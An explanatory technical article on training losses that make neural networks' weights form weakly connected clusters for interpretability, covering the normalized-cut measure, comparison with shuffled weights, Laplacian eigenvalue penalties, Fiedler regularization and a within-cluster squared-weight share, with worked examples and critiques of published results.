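# Training losses that separate a neural network's neurons into weakly connected clusters

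## Clusters in a network's weights and how they are measured

A clusterability loss is a term that researchers add to a neural network's training objective so that its neurons form clusters, with strong connections within each cluster and weak connections between clusters. The aim is interpretability, which means understanding how a trained network arrives at its outputs. If little passes between two clusters, a person could examine one without having to understand the other at the same time. The small literature on these losses starts from a way of measuring clusterability, the extent to which a network's weights already lie within clusters rather than between them.

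A neural network is a function built from many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. The weights between two adjacent layers form a table called the weight matrix, with one entry for each pair of neurons drawn from the two layers, so two layers of 256 neurons have 65,536 weights between them. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on examples with known answers. Researchers can add to this task loss any other quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, and training then lowers the sum.

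The task loss does not favour separate groups of neurons. In a fully connected layer, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, and any division of labour that develops may span all of them. Separate groups might still form without a loss that encourages them, and checking for them requires a measure of clustering.

### The weight graph and the normalized cut

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the usual measure, which represents a network as a graph, here called the weight graph. Each neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so weights of −2 and +2 give equally strong edges. The graph leaves out the biases, the data and any information about which neurons are active together.

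In convolutional networks, a common design for images, each layer consists of channels that slide small filters across the image. Two channels in adjacent layers are connected by a small grid of weights (three by three, for instance) rather than the single weight that connects two ordinary neurons. Filan and colleagues treat each channel as a node and use the grid's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, as the strength of the edge. Using the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, hardly changed the results. For these networks, they leave the input layer and the final fully connected layers out of the graph.

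Three definitions follow. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of the edges attached to it. The volume of a group of neurons, vol(X), is the sum of their degrees. And for a division of the network into k clusters X₁, …, X_k, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

n-cut = W₁/vol(X₁) + W₂/vol(X₂) + … + W_k/vol(X_k),

where Wᵢ is the total strength of the edges that lead from cluster Xᵢ to neurons outside it. A low n-cut means a clusterable network.

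In an example with four neurons a, b, c and d, the edges a-b and c-d have strength 3 and the edge b-c has strength 1. The neurons' degrees are 3, 4, 4 and 3. The clusters {a, b} and {c, d} each have a volume of 7, and only the edge of strength 1 runs between them, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.286. Splitting the neurons into {a, c} and {b, d} cuts every edge, so the n-cut is 7/7 + 7/7 = 2, the worst value possible with two clusters.

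The division by volume is there to prevent lopsided answers. As Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Cuts and Data Clustering via Matrix Fractional Programming*, explain, an algorithm that minimizes only the total strength of the cut edges tends to put nearly everything into one cluster and leave the others almost empty. Suppose a fifth neuron e hangs from d by an edge of strength 0.5. The cheapest plain cut now slices off e alone, at a cost of 0.5. The n-cut of that split is 1.03, because the edge that leaves {e} is all the volume {e} has, whereas the sensible split into {a, b} and {c, d, e} scores 0.27. (Chen and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the sum, as many authors do. Filan and colleagues omit it, so their values are twice as large.)

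The n-cut can also be read as a probability. If we pick one of the k clusters with equal probability, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. In the four-neuron example, this is 0.286/2, or one in seven. This probability is a fair guide to the overall share of weight that crosses between clusters, but the two can differ when the clusters have unequal volumes, because the first draw counts small clusters as much as large ones.

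Finding the division with the lowest n-cut takes too much computation for all but very small networks. Filan and colleagues therefore use spectral clustering, which approximates that division using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. They define a network's n-cut as the n-cut of the division this method returns, normally with k = 12. A low n-cut also doesn't guarantee that the division is correct. When Chen and colleagues started their own algorithm from the correct grouping of data sets with known categories, the grouping got worse as the algorithm lowered the n-cut.

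### Why the comparison with shuffled weights matters

An n-cut is hard to interpret on its own because uneven weights lower it wherever they are. If nearly all of a layer's weights are close to zero and a few are large, the large ones will link some neurons into pairs and small chains even if they are placed at random, and a clustering algorithm can group those chains and produce a low n-cut. To control for this, Filan and colleagues make 50 shuffled copies of the trained network by randomly rearranging the entries of each layer's weight matrix, then cluster each copy and record its n-cut. Relative clusterability is the amount by which the trained network's n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies. If it is lower than all 50, the result is significant at a level just under 2%.

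Their basic test case was a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained five networks under each condition and measured them before and after pruning, a further phase of training that sets 90% of the weights to zero. In the table below, dropout means setting the outputs of random neurons to zero during training, and L1 regularization means penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values. At random initialization, such networks have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

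| Training method | Pruned | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | 10.024 | 10.165 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain | yes | 8.880 | 9.183 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | yes | 8.350 | 9.247 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 regularization | no | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L1 regularization | yes | 10.063 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

The L1 rows show why the comparison with shuffled weights is needed. Without pruning, the L1 networks have a lower n-cut than the plain ones, so they look more clusterable. But randomly shuffling their weights lowers the n-cut further, to 6.50. Their low n-cut therefore does not come from a clustered arrangement of the weights, and the arrangement that training produced is much less clusterable than a random one.

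Ordinary training leaves the plain networks' weights somewhat more clustered than chance, a difference that is statistically solid but small in practice. Dividing the n-cut of 10.024 by the 12 clusters shows that about 84% of edge ends, drawn as above, lead out of their cluster, compared with 85% in the shuffles. After pruning, the figures are 74% and 77%. Even in the pruned network, someone who studied one cluster alone would be ignoring about three quarters of its connections.

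The number of clusters affects these figures considerably. With k = 2, the pruned MNIST networks have an n-cut of only 0.333, which means that about one in six edge ends belongs to an edge between clusters. Their shuffled versions have about the same n-cut, 0.330, probably because a division into two can separate the early layers from the late ones, which gives a low n-cut in any layered network, whatever its weights. Filan and colleagues got consistent results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters and conjecture that the number matters only when it is too small.

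Results for convolutional networks are more mixed. Small ones trained on MNIST without pruning or regularization had an n-cut of 10.687, compared with 10.673 for their shuffles, so they showed no relative clusterability. Larger ones trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles only with both dropout and pruning. Six well-known ImageNet networks were each more clusterable than at least 98 of 100 shuffles, though sometimes only slightly. Inception-V3, for example, had an n-cut of 2.906, compared with 2.938 for its shuffles. Only a quarter of its edge ends leave their cluster, but the fraction is nearly as low in its shuffles, and Filan and colleagues attribute its low n-cut to the network's modular design. Lange and colleagues also found, in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, that dropout increased modularity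 dramatically, while other forms of regularization had more modest effects.

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result using a different measure. It divides the neurons on either side of a single weight matrix into clusters and computes the share of the total squared weight that belongs to connections within clusters. With two clusters in a CIFAR-10 network, this share reached about 0.6, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. The paper also reports similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

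### Clustered weights and specialized clusters

Clusters in a network's weights are a feature of its structure, and they don't necessarily specialize in different jobs. Researchers can detect clusters from the weights alone, but to test for specialization they have to run the network, usually with some of its neurons switched off. Clusters make a network easier to interpret only if they specialize, because a cluster that does a bit of everything is no easier to understand for having few outside connections.

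Filan and colleagues suspected that structure comes from specialization, and they built data sets to test this. In one, each image shows two different digits side by side and the label is the last digit of their sum, so a network could devote different neurons to each half. In a control version, both halves show the same digit, so either half is enough. After pruning, the networks for the two-digit task had an n-cut 0.72 below that of their shuffled versions, compared with only 0.11 for the control networks, as the hypothesis predicts. But when they repeated the test with pictures of clothing, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.35. They also mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If clusters arose because different neurons handle different kinds of input, networks trained on the mixture should have been more clusterable, with a lower n-cut, than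 those trained on either ingredient alone. Their n-cut was 7.955, between the values for lines alone (7.361) and digits alone (8.880).

The result that fits the hypothesis least well comes from networks trained on random noise. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 noise images with random labels, far too many to memorize, the networks showed no relative clusterability. With 3,000 such images, the networks could memorize every label, and after pruning all ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Their n-cut was 8.746, slightly below that of the networks trained on real digits. Clusterability therefore seems to accompany fitting the data, even when the labels are random and the task has no meaningful parts to divide among clusters.

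A more direct test is to silence some of the neurons and measure how much accuracy falls. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the earlier paper in which Filan's group first measured n-cuts, describes a network trained on clothing images and divided into ten clusters. The researchers silenced the part of a cluster that lay in a given layer. They counted that part as important if it made up at least 5% of the layer and if silencing it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than silencing any of 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. Some parts met these criteria, but many were too small or had little effect on accuracy.

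Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to a range of image classifiers and also tested the clusters for coherence, meaning whether the neurons in a cluster respond to the same thing. Clusters were important more often than random sets of neurons were, although in several networks the typical cluster was no more important than a random set. The clusters were coherent in one sense, because a single synthetic image could excite a cluster's neurons together more strongly than one could excite a random set. They were not coherent with respect to the labels. In every network where Hod and colleagues silenced neurons, silencing a cluster hurt the different classes more evenly, on average, than silencing random neurons did. So if an ordinary network's clusters specialize, they do so on features of the input and not on classes.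 In a related result, Lange and colleagues found that methods that group neurons by their relation to the inputs agree with one another, as do methods that group them by their relation to the outputs, but the two kinds of method agree little with each other.

### From a measurement to a training loss

The 2020 paper described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense" and left open whether networks could be trained directly for modularity. In 2021, Filan and colleagues tried this on a small fully connected network by adding a penalty on eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the weight graph. In a related approach, *Seeing is Believing* (2023) places the neurons in a geometric space and adds a penalty proportional to the length of each connection, so that strong connections become local.

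*Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) introduced a simpler loss that works on clusters fixed in advance. They reported that it produced clusters with different, disjoint and smaller circuits for the CIFAR-10 labels. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular function. Golechha withdrew the preprint in July 2025 in favour of a successor with a changed author list and substantially changed content. In the successor's third version, from the same month, Golechha and colleagues still claim that the circuits are smaller, but no longer that the clusters specialize. They find that networks trained for clusterability show no more task specialization than ordinary ones.

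## Penalizing the eigenvalues of the weight graph

Training cannot lower the n-cut directly, because a neuron's membership jumps from one cluster to another instead of changing gradually. Filan and colleagues therefore penalized the small eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weight graph. These change smoothly with the weights, and several of them are close to zero when the graph has nearly fallen apart into separate pieces. In their experiment the training objective was

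total loss = task loss + λ(μ₂ + μ₃ + μ₄),

where μ₂, μ₃ and μ₄ are the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues and λ is the penalty strength, a number that sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task. (Most authors write λ for the eigenvalues themselves.)

### The graph Laplacian and its zero eigenvalues

The graph Laplacian is computed from a table A with one row and one column for each neuron. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between neurons i and j, or zero if they have no edge. The sum of row i is the neuron's degree dᵢ. The Laplacian is L = D − A, where D is a table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹L, divides each row of L by that neuron's degree so that heavily connected neurons don't dominate.

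An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, and the constant is the eigenvalue. For the normalized Laplacian the list has one number per neuron, and the eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 2. A quotient shows what they measure. If f assigns the number fᵢ to neuron i, let

R(f) = Σ Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² / Σ dᵢfᵢ²,

where the upper sum runs over the edges and the lower sum over the neurons. R is small when strong edges join neurons with similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue, μ₁, is the minimum of R, and it is always 0, because giving every neuron the same number makes all the differences vanish. The second, μ₂, is the minimum over assignments that balance around zero, meaning that Σ dᵢfᵢ = 0. This condition rules out giving every neuron the same number.

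The earlier example graph has edges a-b and c-d of strength 3 and an edge b-c of strength 1. Deleting b-c leaves two disconnected pairs in which every neuron has degree 3. Assigning 1 to a and b and −1 to c and d satisfies the balance condition, and both remaining edges join neurons with equal numbers, so R is 0 and therefore μ₂ is 0. The same construction works for any graph in two pieces, with the two numbers adjusted to the pieces' volumes. Conversely, μ₂ is 0 only when the graph is disconnected. R can be 0 only if every edge joins neurons with equal numbers, and in a connected graph every neuron would then have the same number, which violates the balance condition. Restoring b-c with strength w raises μ₂ to w/(3 + w), which is 0.25 for the original strength of 1.

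More generally, μₖ is 0 exactly when the graph has at least k disconnected pieces, a known result restated in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities* (Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan, 2011). Penalizing the second to fourth eigenvalues therefore pushes the network towards four separate pieces.

### What a small eigenvalue guarantees

A trained network will rarely fall apart completely, so the penalty is useful only if a small eigenvalue also implies a good division. The Cheeger inequality gives such a guarantee for two groups. Define the expansion of a group of neurons as the strength of the edges leaving it divided by its volume, which is the group's own term in the n-cut. Let ρₖ be the lowest value for which the graph has k disjoint groups that all have an expansion of ρₖ or less. Then

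μ₂/2 ≤ ρ₂ ≤ √(2μ₂).

The left side implies that a graph with two well-separated groups has a small μ₂, and the right side implies that a graph with a small μ₂ has two such groups. The right side is loose. In the four-neuron example, μ₂ is 0.25, so the inequality places ρ₂ between 0.125 and 0.71, and the true value is 1/7, or about 0.14. μ₂ would have to be 0.005 or lower for the inequality to guarantee that no more than 10% of either group's edge strength leaves that group.

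For k groups, Lee and colleagues proved that

μₖ/2 ≤ ρₖ ≤ O(k²)√μₖ,

where O(k²) stands for some fixed constant times k². An expansion can never exceed 1, so the upper bound is informative only when it is below 1. Even if the constant were 1, four groups would require a μ₄ below 1/256. These groups may also leave some neurons out. For a division that covers the whole graph, the factor in their theorem grows to k⁴, and μ₄ would have to be below 1/65,536. Some dependence on k is unavoidable, and *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024) notes that for large k the bounds can become trivial. *Improved Cheeger's Inequality* (2013) gives a bound proportional to μₖ instead of its square root, which helps when μₖ is small and a later eigenvalue is large, though its factor also grows steeply with k.

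The penalty μ₂ + μ₃ + μ₄ is a lower bound on the four-way n-cut. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) shows that the n-cut of a division into two clusters equals R(f) for a balanced assignment with only two values, one for each cluster. The minimum of R over all balanced assignments, with any value allowed for any neuron, is μ₂, so μ₂ cannot exceed the lowest two-way n-cut. In the example, μ₂ is 0.25 and the n-cut is 0.286. The formulas in *Certifying Global Optimality of Graph Cuts via Semidefinite Relaxation* (2018) extend this to k clusters, where the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues is a lower bound on the n-cut. Since μ₁ is 0, this sum equals the penalty when k is 4.

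Reducing this lower bound makes a low n-cut possible but doesn't produce one. Cheeger-type bounds limit how high the n-cut can be, but they are too weak to guarantee much at realistic values. Filan and colleagues cite these bounds as the reason penalizing the k-th eigenvalue "should produce a network with a low n-cut value for k clusters". The mathematics makes this a reasonable expectation, but it has to be tested on actual networks.

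### How the penalty changes each weight

Training requires the gradient of the penalty, which is the rate at which each eigenvalue changes with a given weight. The derivation is easier with a symmetric version of the normalized Laplacian, S = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2), which has the same eigenvalues. The diagonal entries of S are 1 and its other entries are −Aᵢⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ).

1. Let u be an eigenvector of S with length 1 and eigenvalue μ, so that μ = uᵀSu. If S changes by a small amount dS, then u changes as well, and dμ = uᵀ(dS)u + 2μ(uᵀdu). The last term is zero because u keeps its length. This leaves dμ = Σ uᵢuⱼ dSᵢⱼ, so the derivative of μ with respect to S is the outer product uuᵀ, the table whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢuⱼ.
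2. Strengthening the edge between neurons i and j has two effects on S. It changes the entry for that pair directly, and it raises the degrees dᵢ and dⱼ, which shrinks the entries for all the other edges of the two neurons.
3. The edge strength is the absolute value of the weight w, so its derivative with respect to w is the weight's sign, +1 or −1.

Combining the three steps, and writing fᵢ for uᵢ/√dᵢ, gives

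∂μ/∂w = sign(w) · [(fᵢ − fⱼ)² − μ(fᵢ² + fⱼ²)].

For μ₂ in the four-neuron graph, the numbers f for a, b, c and d are proportional to 4, 3, −3 and −4. The formula gives a slope of about 0.19 for the edge b-c and about −0.03 for each of the edges a-b and c-d. Training moves each weight against its slope, so it weakens the edge between the pairs and strengthens the edges within them.

The formula in the appendix of Filan and colleagues' paper differs from this one by a factor of a half in the terms that come from the degrees, apparently by mistake. In a graph with a single edge, the normalized Laplacian is the same whatever the edge's strength, so the slope must be zero, but the printed formula gives 1/(2w) for an edge of strength w. In the four-neuron graph, the printed formula gives the right signs but makes the push to strengthen the edges within pairs nearly three times too large. If the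 experiment's code followed the printed formula, the networks trained on a somewhat different penalty from the one described.

The penalty's formula contains no cluster labels. A researcher chooses only how many eigenvalues to penalize, and the eigenvectors determine how the neurons are divided. This division can shift as the weights change, and spectral clustering recovers the groups after training. The researcher does not have to guess which neurons belong together, but gives up control over where the division falls. For example, it may separate early layers from late ones instead of separating two parallel streams.

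The derivation assumes that the eigenvalue is distinct from the others. When two eigenvalues are equal, any linear combination of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so uuᵀ depends on which one the software returns. The eigenvalue can also lack a derivative there. If two eigenvalues are 1 + t and 1 − t, the smaller is 1 − |t|, which is not differentiable at t = 0. Tam and Dunson (2020), in *Fiedler Regularization*, argue that exactly equal eigenvalues have negligible probability in practice, because the weights are initialized randomly and the symmetries that cause equal eigenvalues disappear.

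Their argument covers a typical network, but the penalty drives μ₂, μ₃ and μ₄ towards zero, the value of μ₁. The sum of the four smallest eigenvalues stays smooth when they coincide, and can have a corner only where μ₄ equals μ₅. Penalizing μ₂, μ₃ and μ₄ equally is therefore safer than penalizing μ₄ alone.

### The experiment on small digit images

Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST digits shrunk from 28×28 to 7×7 pixels. Their fully connected networks had three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. They trained ten networks with the second, third and fourth eigenvalues penalized at a strength of 0.1, and ten without the penalty. Each network trained for ten passes through the data and then for ten more during pruning. After every step, they rescaled the penalized networks' weights so that a change of scale alone could not lower the penalty. The table gives averages over each set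 of ten runs.

| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.020 | 10.035 | 2 of 10 | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 88.8% | 89.6% |

They conclude that "little accuracy is lost" and that the penalized networks are more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms. The accuracy claim holds before pruning, when test accuracy is 95.9% with the penalty and 95.7% without it, a difference too small to count as a gain. But the claim about relative clusterability is wrong for these unpruned networks. The penalty lowers their n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but it lowers the n-cut of their shuffled copies more, from 10.04 to 8.14. Only one network in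 ten has a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. As with L1 regularization, the lower n-cut seems to come mainly from more uneven weights.

After pruning, the result reverses, and seven of the ten penalized networks beat all their shuffles, compared with four of the ten unpenalized ones. The average gap between a network and its shuffles is 0.80 with the penalty and 0.32 without it. But the penalty also reduces test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%, which is about 1,040 mistakes instead of 660 on MNIST's 10,000 test images. Training accuracy falls from 93.0% to 88.8%, so the penalized networks are worse even at fitting the images they trained on. Pruning lowers test accuracy by 2.3 percentage points without the penalty and by 6.3 with it.

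The claim that "little accuracy is lost" therefore applies to the networks that didn't become relatively clusterable. Those that did lost 3.8 percentage points of accuracy on a task that is easy for ordinary networks. Most of their improvement in n-cut also reflects uneven weights. The penalty lowered the n-cut of the pruned networks by 1.60 and that of their shuffled versions by 1.12, so a better arrangement of the weights accounts for only about 0.48. Even with the penalty, an n-cut of 5.51 with 12 clusters means that, averaged over clusters, about 46% of the edge ends in a cluster belong to edges that leave it, compared with 59% without the penalty.

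The n-cuts in the table may understate what the penalty achieved, because they are for 12 clusters, while the penalty acts on the eigenvalues that matter for a division into four. If a network had separated cleanly into four pieces, the clustering algorithm would still have had to cut those pieces into 12, and the additional cuts would run through densely connected groups. An n-cut for four clusters would have measured the division that the penalty targets, but Filan and colleagues do not report one for these networks. The reported experiment also used only one penalty strength, so it is unclear whether a weaker penalty would have kept the improvement with a smaller downside.

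### Computing cost and convolutional networks

The experiment used a small network to limit computing time. It has 251 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, and about 12,000 weights, while the networks in the main MNIST experiments have 1,818 neurons and about 400,000 weights. The eigenvectors change whenever the weights do, so an exact gradient requires recomputing them at every step. A run of 20 passes takes roughly 9,400 steps. Standard methods for finding all the eigenvalues take time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons, so each computation would take about 380 times as long for the larger network. Tam and Dunson (2023), in *Spectral Gap Regularization of Neural Networks*, call recomputing even the second eigenvector at every step "prohibitively expensive" for all but the smallest networks.

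In the experiment by Filan and colleagues, however, the heavy computation came largely from a coding problem, which, according to a footnote, they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. The experiment's small scale is therefore poor evidence that the method can't run on larger networks, but there are no results from larger networks to show that it works there.

Filan and colleagues report that they failed to make convolutional networks clusterable, either with the penalty or by starting training from weights that already favoured clusters. The positive evidence for this penalty therefore comes from one small fully connected architecture on one simple data set.

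### Other eigenvalue penalties

Tam and Dunson had independently penalized the second eigenvalue a year earlier to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training data that don't carry over to new examples. They hoped that fewer redundant connections would help. They used the plain Laplacian, D − A, whose second eigenvalue is known as the Fiedler value.

They also found a way around the computing cost. Instead of recomputing the eigenvector u at every step, they keep an old one and update it only occasionally, for instance every 100 steps. Between updates, the penalty is

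Σ |wᵢⱼ|(uᵢ − uⱼ)²,

which takes time proportional only to the number of weights. An outdated eigenvector can never make this sum smaller than the true Fiedler value, so training always pushes down on an upper limit. The formula also shows which weights pay. A weight between neurons with similar values of u costs almost nothing, while a weight across the division costs a lot. In their tests the method ran only slightly slower than L1 regularization or dropout.

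On MNIST, with hidden layers of 500 neurons, the Fiedler penalty reached a median test accuracy of 96.1% over five runs, compared with 95.0% for weight decay (a penalty on squared weights), 94.5% for dropout and 90.3% for L1 regularization. On CIFAR-10 it reached 52.3%, compared with 50.6%, 44.6% and 28.9% for the same three methods. On a small set of tumour data, where results varied widely between runs, L1 regularization reached 94.5% and the Fiedler penalty 90.6%. These results suggest that a penalty on connectedness need not ruin accuracy, but Tam and Dunson didn't test a network without regularization, so we can't tell how much the penalty itself changes accuracy. They also didn't check whether the networks had formed clusters.

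Tam and Dunson found that without regularization, the Fiedler value tended to rise during training, so ordinary training made the networks more connected by this measure. With the penalty it fell gradually, and with L1 regularization it often fell so fast that the network became disconnected early on. Disconnection is a problem for a penalty on the second eigenvalue alone, because that eigenvalue reaches 0 as soon as any piece breaks off, however small, and can't be lowered further. They suggest removing the smaller piece from the matrix and continuing with the rest. They also note that one could develop a similar method for the normalized Laplacian, which corresponds to the n-cut.

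Their 2023 paper extends this work with theoretical bounds on how well the penalized networks generalize. It appears to be the only later work that penalizes eigenvalues of a network's own weights. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses eigenvalues only as a measurement. It trains networks with four inputs, encourages modules with a regularization modelled on neural noise, and checks whether four eigenvalues of each layer's Laplacian are near 0 and the rest near 1. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which studies networks that learn by trial and error, instead builds on the connection-length penalty from *Seeing is Believing*.

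## Penalizing the share of weight that crosses clusters

The eigenvalue penalty is expensive because training has to keep working out where the clusters are. Golechha and colleagues avoid that expense by deciding in advance which neurons belong together, so that the penalty only has to add up weights. In the third version of their paper, they apply it to one weight matrix at a time. Every neuron on either side of the matrix has a label from 1 to k, and a weight counts as inside a cluster if the two neurons it connects have the same label. The within-cluster share is

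C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over the weights inside clusters) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all weights),

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight between neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next. C is 1 when every cross-cluster weight is zero. Such a matrix is block-diagonal, because listing the neurons cluster by cluster puts all its nonzero entries in blocks along the diagonal. If the k clusters are of equal size and the weights have nothing to do with the labels, C is about 1/k.

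The training objective is

total loss = task loss − λC.

Subtracting λC from the training loss rewards a high within-cluster share, C. Adding λ(1 − C), a penalty on the cross-cluster share, has the same effect because the two expressions differ only by the constant λ.

### How the term changes each weight

Let S be the total squared weight of the matrix. A small change in Wᵢⱼ changes S at the rate 2Wᵢⱼ. It changes the sum over the inside weights at the same rate if Wᵢⱼ is inside a cluster, and otherwise not at all. The quotient rule then gives

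∂C/∂Wᵢⱼ = 2Wᵢⱼ(1[inside] − C)/S,

where 1[inside] is 1 for a weight inside a cluster and 0 for a cross-cluster weight. In plain gradient descent with step size η, the term therefore multiplies every inside weight by 1 + 2ηλ(1 − C)/S and every cross-cluster weight by 1 − 2ηλC/S. Inside weights grow and cross-cluster weights shrink, each in proportion to its own size, and the signs of the weights stay the same.

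With four clusters, C starts near 0.25, and inside weights grow three times as fast, in percentage terms, as cross-cluster weights shrink. By C = 0.95, cross-cluster weights shrink 19 times as fast as inside weights grow. The two rates always add up to 2ηλ/S, so if S is constant and the task loss is ignored, the ratio of cross-cluster to inside weights falls by nearly the same percentage at every step, and cross-cluster weights approach zero without reaching it. Reducing the ratio from 1 to 0.1 therefore takes about as many steps as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01, but with four clusters the first reduction raises C from 0.25 to 0.971 and the second only from 0.971 to 0.9997.

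The task loss can also keep a cross-cluster weight from shrinking to zero. If g is the slope of the task loss with respect to that weight, the gradients of the task loss and the penalty cancel when the weight's size is |g|S/(2λC). A connection that the task needs therefore remains, but with a smaller weight. If the slope stays the same, doubling λ halves the weight's size and reduces the cross-cluster share, 1 − C, to about a quarter of its previous value.

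Multiplying the matrix by a constant leaves C unchanged because the numerator and denominator scale by the same factor. Training therefore can't reduce this loss term just by shrinking all of a layer's weights, so the weights don't need to be rescaled after every step, which Filan and colleagues did with their eigenvalue penalty.

These formulas describe plain gradient descent, but Golechha and colleagues list Adam as their optimizer. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. Where the clusterability term dominates, a cross-cluster weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever its size, and gets close to zero sooner than it would under exponential decay.

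### What a given value of C means

Because C squares the weights, it can make a layer look more separated than the weights themselves do. Suppose that every inside weight has size a, every cross-cluster weight has size b, and the k clusters are equal. Each neuron then has k − 1 cross-cluster weights for every inside weight, so

C = a²/(a² + (k − 1)b²).

The table gives the solution for b, as well as the share of absolute weight that crosses clusters, which is the quantity that matters for the n-cut.

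| Clusters | C | b as a percentage of a | Cross-cluster share of absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 23% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 13% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 6% | 15% |

A layer with four clusters and a C of 0.95 therefore still has more than a quarter of its absolute weight between clusters. The share expected by chance is three quarters, so the clusters are separated, but much less completely than 0.95 suggests.

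There is still a good argument for squaring the weights. Neuron j receives the sum of Wᵢⱼxᵢ over all neurons i in the previous layer, where xᵢ is the activation of neuron i. Suppose the activations are uncorrelated across examples and all have variance v. Multiplying an activation by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so the variance of neuron j's input is v times the sum of its squared incoming weights. Summed over all neurons in the layer, the variance is vS. The part that comes from other clusters is v times the sum of the squared cross-cluster weights, which is exactly 1 − C of the total.

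Under these assumptions, a C of 0.95 means that 5% of the variance in the signal the layer receives comes from other clusters. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the signal from other clusters has a standard deviation 23% as large as that of the signal from inside the cluster, whatever the number of clusters. The 5% is a total for the layer, so an individual neuron with weak inputs could get most of its signal from other clusters.

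Activations in a trained network are usually correlated, which can make the outside influence larger or smaller. In the extreme case, where all the inputs rise and fall together and all the weights have the same sign, the contributions add up directly. The outside share of the signal then equals the outside share of absolute weight in the table, which is 28% for four clusters at C = 0.95.

### The 2024 formula, Newman's Q and the n-cut

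The preprint that Golechha, Cope and Schoots presented at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop and later withdrew used a different formula, which it called enmeshment:

E = (sum of Wᵢⱼ over the weights inside clusters) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ over all weights).

The name is misleading, since a high E is supposed to mean that the clusters are not enmeshed. A larger problem is that the printed formula sums the signed weights, so positive and negative weights cancel. For example, two cross-cluster weights of 5 and −5 add nothing to the total, so E can equal 1 even in a layer where nearly all the weight crosses between clusters. E also has no maximum, because the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero.

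The signed formula also would not remove cross-cluster weights during training. Its derivative with respect to a weight is (1[inside] − E)/T, where T is the signed total. This derivative is the same for every cross-cluster weight, whatever its size or sign. When T is positive and E lies between 0 and 1, maximizing E pushes positive cross-cluster weights down past zero to negative values.

The code behind the 2024 results may not have followed the printed formula. The preprint describes E as the average fraction of weights inside a cluster, which makes sense only if no term is negative. Both papers also report 0.6 for a division into two clusters, although signed and squared weights would rarely give the same value. In 2025, Golechha and colleagues justified squaring the weights by noting that squared terms can't cancel and that they penalize large weights disproportionately.

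Golechha and colleagues say C was inspired by "community structure", a network science measure usually called modularity and written Q. *Multiway spectral community detection in networks* (2015) defines Q as the fraction of a network's edges that fall within communities minus the fraction expected if the edges were placed at random. *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* explains that this subtraction rules out trivial solutions when the communities are unknown. Dividing by volume does much the same in the n-cut.

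To apply Q to a weight matrix, one can replace the number of edges with the total absolute weight. The expected fraction is then the sum over clusters of (cluster volume / total volume)². If all k clusters have the same volume, this is 1/k, and Q carries the same information as the n-cut:

n-cut = k − 1 − kQ.

The next table compares the four measures on the smallest possible example, a layer with two neurons on each side, split into two clusters that each contain one neuron from each side. Two weights lie inside clusters and two cross between them. Q and the n-cut use the absolute values of the weights.

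| Inside weights | Cross-cluster weights | E | C | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
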